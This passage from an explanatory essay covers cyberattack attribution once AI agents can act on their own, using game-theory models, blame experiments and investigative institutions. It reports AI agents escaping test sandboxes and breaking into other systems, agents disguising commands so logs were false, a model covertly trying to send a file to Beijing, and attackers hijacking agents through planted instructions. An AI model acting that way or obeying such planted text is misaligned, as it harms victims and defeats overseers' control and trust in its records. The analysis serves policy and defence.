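Real governments have rarely gone this far. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, note that the United States did not publicly retaliate for the Chinese theft of 21.5 million federal employees' personal data, the Russian theft of data from JP Morgan Chase, or Iranian cyberattacks. After North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States publicly blamed North Korea but imposed largely symbolic sanctions. Governments may even tolerate physical attacks. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately admit that anything had happened, let alone blame Israel.

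Doubt about who was responsible for an attack has sometimes contributed to restraint. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains this by the difficulty of attribution. According to Baliga and colleagues, Israel was apparently the first state to answer a cyber threat with direct military force, when in 2019 it bombed a building that it said housed hackers working for Hamas. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the hackers did not start that conflict.

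Cyberattacks may be easier to tolerate because they usually destroy little. An article on War on the Rocks, a website about defence, points out that this makes the consequences of both launching and tolerating an attack seem smaller. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that very little of the mayhem people feared has happened, and nothing as destructive as a war. Some analysts at RAND also doubt that AI would itself start a war. The danger described here is compatible with that view, because the AI agent would cause only the accident, and people would still have to blame the wrong culprit and order the retaliation.

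This record is reassuring about theft and spying but less informative about an incident that kills many people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because large, sophisticated attacks needed more experts than attackers could assemble. He expects AI agents to ease that shortage. If so, governments could face much more damaging incidents than those they have tolerated. They have been quicker to use force after physical attacks, as when the United States struck Iranian oil platforms in 1987.

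### When does it pay to blame someone?

Edwards and colleagues describe the decision as a "blame game" between attacker A and victim B. A decides whether to attack, and if it does, B decides whether to blame it. Blaming can include retaliation. A is "vulnerable" if B's response would hurt it, for example by exposing it at an awkward moment. B is "knowledgeable" if it can tell whether A is vulnerable.

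A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker is not vulnerable, a knowledgeable victim blames it only when doing nothing would cost even more, perhaps because the public is angry. A victim that is not knowledgeable has to estimate the probability, *v*, that the attacker is vulnerable. It should blame the attacker if *v* is above this threshold:

*v*\* = (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

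Here *C* is what the victim loses by blaming an attacker it cannot hurt, *g* is what it gains by blaming one it can hurt, and *n* is what it loses by doing nothing.

Using invented values, if *C* is 60, *g* is 20 and *n* is 10, the threshold is 50/80, or about 0.63. If newspapers then demand action and the cost of doing nothing, *n*, rises to 40, the threshold falls to 20/80, or 0.25. At a probability of 0.5, a government that would have kept quiet before should now speak up, even though it has learned nothing new about the attack.

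An attacker that is not vulnerable to blame always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that expects the victim to blame it attacks only when it would gain more from the attack than it would lose from the blame. Knowledge alone therefore does not protect the victim, and Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks. The victim does better to make attacks less rewarding or punishment more painful.

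That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to AI accidents, because the basic game has only one possible attacker, so B never has to ask whether somebody else did it. One way to adapt the game is to count an innocent state among those that blame cannot usefully hurt, since it has no secret operation to expose. *C* would then have to include the innocent state's response, which could harm B far more than embarrassment would. Better attribution would also keep B from punishing an innocent state, a benefit that the original game leaves out. Nobody weighs gains against losses before an AI acts without instructions, so a threat of punishment can work only on the developers and operators who might have prevented the action.

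### Deterrence when there are several suspects

Baliga and colleagues model a defender facing several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it may choose not to. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence. The defender may get a false alarm when nobody has attacked, miss a real attack, or identify the wrong attacker.

The defender uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each suspect is guilty, then compares that probability with what it stands to gain or lose. Let *y* be the benefit of retaliating against a guilty state, measured against a loss of 1 for hitting an innocent one. The defender should retaliate if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 1/4, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

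Attackers can hide behind one another. When one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less. The others therefore run less risk of punishment and attack more often. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot deter its rivals one at a time, and criticise American strategy for concentrating on China and Russia.

An AI accident that looks like an attack would count as a false alarm in this model, and it can be proved from the model that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. The reverse should also hold. If AI agents cause more accidents that look like attacks, each incident becomes weaker evidence against any state, so a rational defender will retaliate less often and real attackers will have less to fear. The accidents would also put innocent states at greater risk. Identifying accidents quickly would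 help with both problems.

Other improvements in attribution can backfire. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which the only possible attacker is North Korea. The United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers in three-quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of cases without an attack. It retaliates only if it thinks North Korea is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Given the assumed gains and losses, North Korea uses one in four of its opportunities to attack, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees the traffic.

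American analysts then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The code makes them certain that North Korea is responsible, but when they see the suspicious traffic without it, they are less sure than before, because a North Korean attack might have contained it. By the same calculation, the United States now retaliates after the traffic alone only a third of the time, and North Korea takes one in three of its opportunities to attack. The United States therefore suffers more attacks even though its evidence has improved.

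Detecting more attacks can have a similar effect if the extra ones are hard to attribute. In another example, Iran gets better at noticing Israeli attacks, but many of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer confidently blame either country, so it stops retaliating, and both countries attack whenever they can. These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. The numbers in the examples were also chosen to show that the effect is possible, so they are not evidence of how common it is.

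As a remedy, Baliga and colleagues suggest that the defender promise in advance to retaliate strongly when the evidence is clear, and sometimes to retaliate less than it otherwise would when the evidence is ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three researchers warn that responding to every cyberattack with "a big cudgel" risks punishing the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. Harding's proposed policy depends on how much harm an attack does, but Baliga and colleagues' model suggests that a policy should also depend on how sure the government is about who attacked.

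The model leaves out the last step on the path to conflict, because a state that suffers unjust retaliation cannot retaliate in turn. The penalty for the mistake is a fixed number, so a government using the model in a real crisis would have to include the risk of war in that number.

### An invented choice between confronting, cooperating and waiting

A simpler calculation can show how sure a government should be before it acts. In this invented case, a cyberattack has killed people, and the culprit is either a rival state or an AI agent acting without instruction. The government can confront the rival, cooperate with it against a runaway agent, or strengthen its defences and wait for evidence. Each number is the loss the government expects, so higher is worse.

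| Response | Loss if the rival did it | Loss if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront the rival | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperate with the rival | 80 | 10 |
| Harden defences and wait | 35 | 30 |

Confronting an innocent rival is the worst outcome because it could start a war and would ruin the chance of cooperating against the AI agent. Cooperating with a guilty rival is almost as bad, since the government would be sharing information with its attacker. Waiting is never disastrous, though it isn't the best response whether the culprit is the rival or the agent.

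Let *p* be the probability that the rival did it. The expected losses are then:

- Confront: 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*
- Cooperate: 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 70*p*
- Harden and wait: 35*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 5*p*

Cooperating is best if *p*, the probability that the rival is guilty, is below about 0.31, and confronting is best if it is above about 0.74. In between, the government should harden its defences and wait. At *p* = 0.6 the rival is probably guilty, but confronting it has an expected loss of 46, compared with 33 for waiting.

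If the government cannot protect itself while it waits, it must choose between the other two responses, and it should confront the rival as soon as *p* passes 0.56. The no-regret measures that RAND's players wanted are valuable partly because they make waiting possible. Good investigators are also valuable, because at *p* = 0.5 waiting has an expected loss of 32.5, while a government that knew the answer immediately could choose the right response and lose only 10.

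The thresholds depend on the losses, and officials may disagree more about the losses than about the evidence. If confronting an innocent rival would probably lead to a major war, the loss from doing so might be 300 instead of 100. The government should then be about 92% sure before confronting anyone.

Waiting may also do more harm than the table assumes. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise simulating a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two congressional committees played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past operations played Beijing. The agent attacked West Coast ports, causing roughly three to five days of disruption, and later turned to the software that schedules cargo. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that Beijing gained from delay and uncertainty when Washington had to decide and mobilise. An AI agent's choices in a three-move game only illustrate what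 Chinese commanders might do, but they show why a victim could not safely wait for weeks.

If waiting while a guilty rival moved its forces led to a loss of 60 instead of 35, the government should wait only when *p* was between 0.50 and about 0.58. A small change in the evidence could then lead the government to confront the rival instead of cooperating with it. Officials could widen that range before a crisis by making ports, power stations and military communications harder to disrupt, because a rival would then gain less from the delay.

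## Could a state pass off an attack as an AI acting on its own?

A government that carried out an attack could also try to benefit from this confusion by admitting that one of its AI agents did the damage but denying that anyone had told it to. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has done this. But states have long denied attacks that others carried out for them, and the AI accidents of 2026 have made this new kind of denial believable.

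### What an "AI accident" adds to denial

Governments sometimes tolerate, and sometimes direct, criminals whose attacks suit them. In 2014 hackers stole data from at least 500 million accounts at the e-mail provider Yahoo. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB with directing two criminal hackers in the theft and related break-ins. The Kremlin denied that any Russian agency was involved, and Russia did not hand over the officers. But Canadian police arrested one of the hackers, Karim Baratov. Prosecutors said an FSB officer had paid him to break into accounts at other e-mail providers. He pleaded guilty, and a US court sentenced him to five years in prison. His lawyers said he had not known he was working for the FSB.

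Police cannot arrest an AI agent or offer it a shorter sentence for naming whoever deployed it. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), states or criminals could place agents around the world with few traces linking the agents to the people who made or deployed them. The officers who launched an agent would still know the state was responsible, but they could stay in their own country, beyond the reach of foreign police.

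A state's claim that an AI acted on its own would also be more believable now than a few years ago, because since July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* (2026). A late admission would not look unusual either. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

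Claiming an accident also gives the state a respectable reason to keep its records secret. While a government that denies any link with a gang is claiming to have no records of the attack, one that admits to an accident must have some. But it can say that releasing them would reveal what its models can do and which software weaknesses it knows about.

Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, points out that a false flag may draw the victim's retaliation onto whoever the attacker pretends to be. By contrast, a state that claims its AI attacked by accident doesn't need to frame anyone. It can tell the truth about the agent, the servers and the commands, and lie only about whether it ordered the attack. Most of the technical evidence would therefore support its story.

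### Ways to stage an accident

A government laboratory, or a company close to the government, could claim that an agent had escaped its test environment and broken into a foreign ministry. Investigators could compare this claim with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been misusing an internal service for weeks beforehand, and the only customer files they opened seemed to relate to their test. A genuine escape should leave similar traces, such as earlier warning signs and visits to places that would not interest a spy. The claim would be hard to believe if the agent went straight to the ministry's negotiating papers or started with passwords that its makers must have collected in advance. But a careful state could choose a test whose answers might plausibly be in the network it wanted to enter.

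Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common international record of control failures and near misses. With such a record, investigators could check whether a claimed escape resembled the laboratory's earlier ones. They would have reason to doubt the claim if the laboratory had never reported a near miss and its first escape reached a rival's defence ministry.

A target that suits the state is suspicious, but one such target doesn't prove much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of claimed accidents are staged, and that 90% of staged accidents hit a target that suits the state, compared with 5% of genuine ones. After one claimed accident at such a target, the probability that the state staged it is about 49% (0.045 ÷ 0.0925). After two, it is about 94%. This assumes that genuine accidents are independent of each other, which may not be true, since the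 same faulty agent could attack the same kind of system twice. Even so, a state could use the excuse once much more safely than twice.

**Giving an agent a vague goal.** An intelligence service could tell an agent to reduce a rival's oil exports without saying how. If the agent wrecked a terminal, the service could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack. Operators already work somewhat like this. In the 2025 campaign that Anthropic called GTG-1002, people set only objectives and rough limits, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*.

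The logs of such an operation might contain no order to do the harm, so investigators would have to find out what the operators expected. Rehearsals would be the best evidence. If the service had run the agent against a copy of the terminal and watched it cause damage, it knew the goal was likely to lead to harm. The operators' response to the real attack would also be evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it recognised its agents' work. By contrast, operators who watched for days without stopping the agent or warning the victim had at least accepted the harm. In any event, a vague goal gives the state little legal protection, as the invented case of the port's cranes showed.

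**The state could use an open-weight model that anyone could have run.** It could then rent servers under a false name, admit nothing, and leave others to guess whether a stranger had lost control of an agent. It might also plant a log in which an invented hobbyist gives the agent a harmless task. Investigators would have no developer to ask for logs, so missing logs would not be a sign of guilt. They would have to look at who paid for the servers, whether a known group had used them before, and which state would be interested in all the targets. This is probably the hardest method to expose, but it also gives the state the least control over what people believe, and a victim with a hostile neighbour may blame that neighbour anyway.

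Asking who benefits is a poor test, because somebody benefits from almost any accident. Evidence from before the attack, such as orders, rehearsals or earlier spying on the target, is much better, though usually much harder to get.

The victim may also see through the excuse and accept it anyway. Maurer points out that very few states can attribute cyber operations with high confidence, so a state can send a signal that only a capable rival will recognise. A staged AI accident could work the same way. The rival's intelligence service would know the attack was deliberate, but its government could publicly call it an accident and avoid having to retaliate. Maurer thinks such operations have to stay limited, because serious damage would attract attention and require a response.

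### What the excuse costs

A state that successfully denies any link with a proxy pays nothing. The accident excuse, by contrast, begins with an admission that someone in the country built a dangerous agent and failed to contain it. It is also getting harder to say that nobody could have foreseen this. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects OpenAI to be able to point to the lack of precedent but thinks later defendants won't. Proving that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

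An admission also leads to demands for access. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into the whole industry. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A foreign victim could make similar demands of a government. To satisfy them with forged records, the government would need transcripts that matched whatever the victim had logged and engineers who kept quiet, but it could also refuse the demands. *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) observes that institutions can investigate only as far as AI laboratories choose to share their data, and a military laboratory will presumably share less than OpenAI did.

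Finally, somebody would still have to answer for the damage, even if the state blamed the AI. If the agent belonged to the army, the state would probably owe compensation for any breach of international law. If it belonged to a company, the company could face lawsuits and lose customers, so it might not agree to take the blame unless the government controlled it. These consequences may not deter a determined state, which might rather pay compensation for an accident than face a missile strike in retaliation for an attack.

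### Is "rogue" the right word?

The excuse depends on people accepting that an AI can go "rogue". Critics think the word hides the role of the people who chose the agent's goal and limits. Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, accepts that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted on their own but thinks this doesn't change who is responsible (Werner, in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*). He holds the company behind them accountable for building a system that could act autonomously, loosening its safeguards for a test and failing to contain it. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage, though he was not sure he would go that far (Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026)).

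The word describes something real, because nobody is known to have ordered the attack. OpenAI referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is compatible with Werner's argument, which is about who is responsible for the attack, not who ordered it. A state using the excuse would want its audience to conclude that nobody is responsible because nobody ordered the attack.

California is testing a version of this question in court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in what Reuters calls the first suit by a US state over the AI cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

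Bonta does not need to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack. He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community. He wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has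 ruled on the allegations.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. An early settlement would prevent that.

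OpenAI may find the excuse more useful against a criminal charge. Calo said a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that it should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers. A foreign intelligence service would be in a stronger position than any company, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts and no Californian judge can make a foreign state hand over its logs.

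### Whom do people blame?

A government deciding whether to accept the excuse will also consider what its voters believe. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American adults. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on questions such as how far each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved, so they could give both high scores.

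In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. The table shows the average ratings.

| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack banks | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI seeks power and decides by itself to get money by hacking banks | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

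Most of the blame moved from the user to the AI once the AI chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well did not significantly change how far people thought it had caused the loss. A state might therefore gain as much by saying that its agent chose a harmful method as by making the less believable claim that the agent also chose the goal. But users who had only asked for money still scored about 50, so the excuse would not clear a state completely.

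Other experiments suggest how a state might present its story. In a version with the roles reversed, where a human hacked the banks after an AI had asked for money, the human scored 93 as a cause, compared with 80 for an AI that did the same thing. Blaming a machine may therefore do a state less harm than blaming an officer who disobeyed orders. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's score as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same.

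Developers fared worse in another experiment, where the story included a company that had either ignored alarming test results or not tested the AI at all. Participants judged the company much the same in both versions, so not knowing about the danger didn't help it. When the company had skipped the tests, participants rated it about as much a cause as the AI, and adding the company to the story lowered the user's ratings. A state would therefore do better to pose as the unlucky user of somebody else's agent than to admit that it had built the agent.

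The stories stated who had decided what, so these results show how people divide responsibility when they know what happened, not how they judge whether a government is lying. The stories also involved stolen money, with no deaths and no rival state. Citizens who already distrusted the accused country, or had lost relatives in the attack, might not believe the excuse.

### When the state is innocent

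Investigators who expect states to falsely blame AI for attacks could end up punishing an innocent state. Suppose an army's test agent escapes by accident, and the army refuses to share the agent's transcripts because they describe secret weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), a proposal for holding states accountable, acknowledges that governments may refuse outside scrutiny by citing sovereignty. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. If 90% of guilty states and 70% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 50% to only 56%. No government is publicly known to have faced a demand for such records after an AI accident. The nearest case is OpenAI's, where outside investigators found no order to attack, but California still accuses the company of withholding information.

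A third party could also stage an "AI accident" to set two rivals against each other. It might plant instructions in data that a company's agents commonly read, so that the agents break into a foreign ministry. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that attackers may take over other people's agents in this way. Unless the company checked everything its agents had read, it would find no order to attack and would honestly report an accident. Nobody has publicly documented a complete operation like this, but attackers have carried out parts of one. Intruders have stolen access to other people's AI services, and the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware planted false evidence implicating North Korea.

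An AI's own behaviour can also implicate a state by chance, and something close to this happened in October 2026. The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

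On a government network, the model's attempt to reach a server in China would have looked very much like Chinese spying, with an attempt to hide it. Outside researchers thought the model had probably picked up the habit in training, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. If its practice tasks often involved saving files to Alibaba's servers, it might save files there by default. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete. Cohere replied that it had done this only afterwards, to investigate, and that the original attempt was unprompted. Cohere sells AI models to governments, so it has a commercial interest in doubts about free Chinese ones.

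Cohere saw Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model try to upload files to Beijing in fewer than one in 100,000 of its actions, but a service handling ten million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. Cohere could not tell whether the cause was a leftover from training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could determine this (The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026)). Since anyone can download the model, an agent run by an American company could send files to Beijing without anyone in China having asked for them.

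## Whose finding would rival states believe?

If an AI model on an American government network tried to send files to Beijing, as Alibaba's model did in Cohere's test, Washington would have little reason to trust a Chinese explanation, and Beijing would have just as little reason to trust an American finding that it was spying. A government that ordered an attack will usually deny it whatever the evidence, so its denial doesn't show that the investigators failed. Investigators have a better chance of convincing an innocent government that wants to clear itself, and other governments that must decide whether to support sanctions.

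### Why an accuser's evidence rarely persuades the accused

In October 2016 the United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, and on 29 December it published a technical report that included malware samples. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, the report offered little forensic evidence for the accusation. US agencies may have had much better evidence from secret sources, but outsiders could not check it, and Russia denied the charge.

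*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of cyberattacks across borders, found that officials often went public for political reasons and withheld evidence that would reveal their sources and methods. Investigators also had no common method for weighing evidence or common scale of confidence. According to the study, a credible finding needs strong evidence, skilled investigators with a record of being right, a reputation for objectivity, and a transparent method that independent experts review. An intelligence agency can have the evidence and skills and still fail to convince a rival state, which will doubt its objectivity and cannot examine its method.

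More openness would not end every dispute. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argues that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. Two governments could agree that every entry in a log is accurate and still disagree about whether a state that sheltered the operator should be held responsible for the attack.

Governments increasingly rely on private companies for the technical work of attribution, according to ORF America's *Background Paper No. 18*. In an AI case, the company with the best evidence may be the one whose agent did the damage, and it will often be based in one of the two countries in dispute. A Chinese ministry that received OpenAI's transcripts from Washington would depend on both the company and the government it suspected.

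The accused state may also hold the best evidence and hide it. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, and all 269 people on board died. Moscow said the aircraft had been spying, and Washington said it had gone off course by mistake. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, and their government kept them secret. Neutral investigators could not examine the tapes until January 1993, when Russia handed them over after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, then concluded that the autopilot had not been following the planned route and the crew had not noticed.

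### What existing investigators can do

The closest models come from chemical weapons and from another shot-down airliner.

| Investigators | Task | Access to evidence | Can they name a culprit? | Did the accused accept the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Find out whether anyone used chemical or biological weapons | In practice, they need the consent of the country where the attack happened | No | Syria let them in during 2013, but it and Russia blamed rebels for the attack |
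| Investigation and Identification Team | Find out who used chemical weapons in Syria | Samples, witnesses and satellite images, but the Assad government refused to cooperate | Yes, if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" it | No |
| Joint investigation of flight MH17 | Gather evidence for a criminal trial | Wreckage, witnesses and intercepted calls, but not Russian military records | Yes, and prosecutors can charge people | No |

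Under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, any member state can ask for an investigation, and the Secretary-General picks experts from lists that governments supply. A team was already in Damascus when rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit the suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. It confirmed the sarin and, without accusing anyone, published the direction from which two of the rockets had come. Human Rights Watch plotted both directions on a map and found that the lines crossed at a Syrian army base, although other analysts disputed how far the rockets could fly. Investigators who cannot name a culprit can still publish evidence that others can use to argue about who was responsible.

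In 2015 the UN Security Council went further and created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty watchdog, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted in favour. In 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the watchdog's own staff identify culprits, which led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Syria rejected the finding, but in April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights.

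Part of the case on the 2017 Khan Shaykhun attack rested on samples of a sarin ingredient that the OPCW obtained when Syria surrendered its declared chemical stockpile in 2014. Laboratories later found the same chemical markers in sarin from the attack. The OPCW already held the samples, so the comparison did not depend on Syria's cooperation. An AI investigation would benefit if developers deposited comparable evidence before an accident.

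Investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine examined the downing of MH17, a Malaysian airliner hit by a missile over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. In 2018 they traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Russia predictably rejected the findings, but Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, also called the charges political in 2019, even though his country had taken part in the investigation. The investigators were able to use secret evidence because the United States gave them a written account of where the missile had come from and let Dutch officials with security clearance examine the classified material behind it, without making it public. That arrangement might satisfy an ally, but Russia had no reason to trust the Dutch officials.

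### Why cyberspace has no equivalent

Davis and colleagues proposed a permanent organisation of companies, researchers and other non-state experts to investigate major cyberattacks. It would say who was responsible, as confidently and precisely as the evidence allowed, publish its reasons, and leave decisions about punishment to others. States could not be formal members, because the researchers thought government participation would bring the same suspicion that surrounds government accusations. They pointed out that private investigators had attributed many attacks without secret intelligence, but accepted that the organisation would sometimes be unable to reach an answer without it.

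RAND's researchers called the proposal preliminary and left most questions of funding and governance to the organisation's future members. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* quotes the study's lead author describing it as "a first step". Microsoft, which had paid for the study, changed its own earlier proposal so that the organisation would be non-governmental, according to a comment on the website of the Internet Governance Project, an academic group. The commenter thought the organisation would also need legal immunity, presumably because people it accused might sue.

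Nobody has set up such an organisation. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr offers part of the explanation in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*. Companies and think tanks already blame states for attacks, often faster and in more detail than governments do, and a new institution would take a long time to get started. Western governments also began accusing other states more often, and more often jointly, from 2017. A government with its own intelligence and allies who will repeat its accusation gains little from an outside body that might contradict it. Companies can already solve the easy cases, and the organisation would be least able to help with the hard ones, which require intercepts or informers.

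In 2021 all UN members endorsed a framework for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but they gave nobody the job of investigating breaches. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* observes that agreeing on norms has not been enough to make states follow them.

The kind of organisation RAND proposed may be better suited to investigating AI accidents than the hacking it was meant for. Most of the evidence that would show whether an incident was an accident is in a company's records, so investigators might not need an intelligence agency's help. A developer whose agent acted without instruction also has a reason to give them access, unlike a hacker.

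### What an AI investigation would need

Investigators need logs that nobody has altered since the incident. A developer can give some assurance of this without handing the logs over. Every hour, it could run them through a hash function and deposit the result with institutions in several countries. A hash function turns a file into a short string that changes completely if anyone edits a single character. If the developer later produced the logs, anyone could recompute the string and compare. But a matching string does not show that the logs were true or complete when they were hashed. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised their commands as they ran, so the logs would have passed this check and still been false.

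Investigators can check even less about most aspects of an AI system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. Experts on either side can check a physical measurement like that against an objective standard. AI researchers have no comparable test of whether a model will cause harm, and the methods for reading a model's internal workings are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

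Investigators also need the model to repeat the agent's actions. A developer could keep an encrypted copy and split the key with a neutral institution, so that neither could open it alone. Investigators would supply the original prompts and memory, and learn only how often the harm happened again. A rival government might suspect the developer of substituting a better-behaved model, but it could compare the file's hash with one deposited before the incident. The government would still have to trust the computers that ran the test and the copy of the victim's network used in it.

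Aviation offers a better precedent than chemical weapons for investigators whom both sides trust. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may send representatives. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and governments that disagree with the report can have their comments attached. After an AI accident, the victim's country could lead, and the developer's and operator's countries could send representatives. The investigators might sign a common account of what the agent did, even if their governments argued about responsibility.

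The remaining requirement is a way for a state or company to say "this was ours" convincingly and without giving away secrets. It could work like this:

1. The victim gives neutral investigators its full record of the attack but publishes only an outline.
2. Whoever thinks the agent was theirs searches their own logs and submits details missing from the outline, such as the order of the commands or the names of files the agent created.
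3. The investigators compare the two and announce only whether they match.

If the outline listed ten commands without their order, a random guess at the order would have about one chance in 3.6 million of being right (10! = 3,628,800). The developer would reveal only what the victim already had. Hugging Face and OpenAI did something similar by accident when they compared details that Hugging Face had not published.

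A match under this procedure shows only that someone has the agent's records. Someone may still have ordered the attack, and an intelligence service could pass the test while lying about its intentions. The procedure also cannot prove that a state did not control the agent, since a guilty state can submit nothing. An innocent government would be cleared only once someone else produced a match.

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack is the nearest thing to a trial of these arrangements.

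| Requirement | What the outside investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Preserved logs** | Agents' transcripts and a copy of their message board, both from OpenAI | A second copy out of the agents' reach, the times of individual actions, and records of events after 13 July |
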